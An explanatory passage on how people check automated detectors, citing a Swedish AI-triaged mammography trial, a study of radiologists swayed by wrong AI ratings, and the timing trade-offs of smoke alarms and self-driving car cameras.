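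Someone has to check the cases a detector leaves unanswered. In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In one group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and each went to one radiologist, or to two if its score was among the highest. In the other group, two radiologists read each mammogram. The software group had 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with a similar rate of false positives. Radiologists in that group also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from sending the riskiest cases to a second reader.

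Seeing the machine's answer can also make a reviewer repeat its mistakes. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the machine's.

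Some detectors can't safely delay a response to check further. While a smoke alarm stays silent to take a second reading, the people asleep upstairs get no warning, just as if it had found no fire. A car at 100 km/h travels about 14 metres in the half second that a camera needs to record 15 more frames. Engineers have to decide beforehand what the car does in that half second. Braking for every unfamiliar object would also be dangerous if 98% of the monitor's alarms are false.
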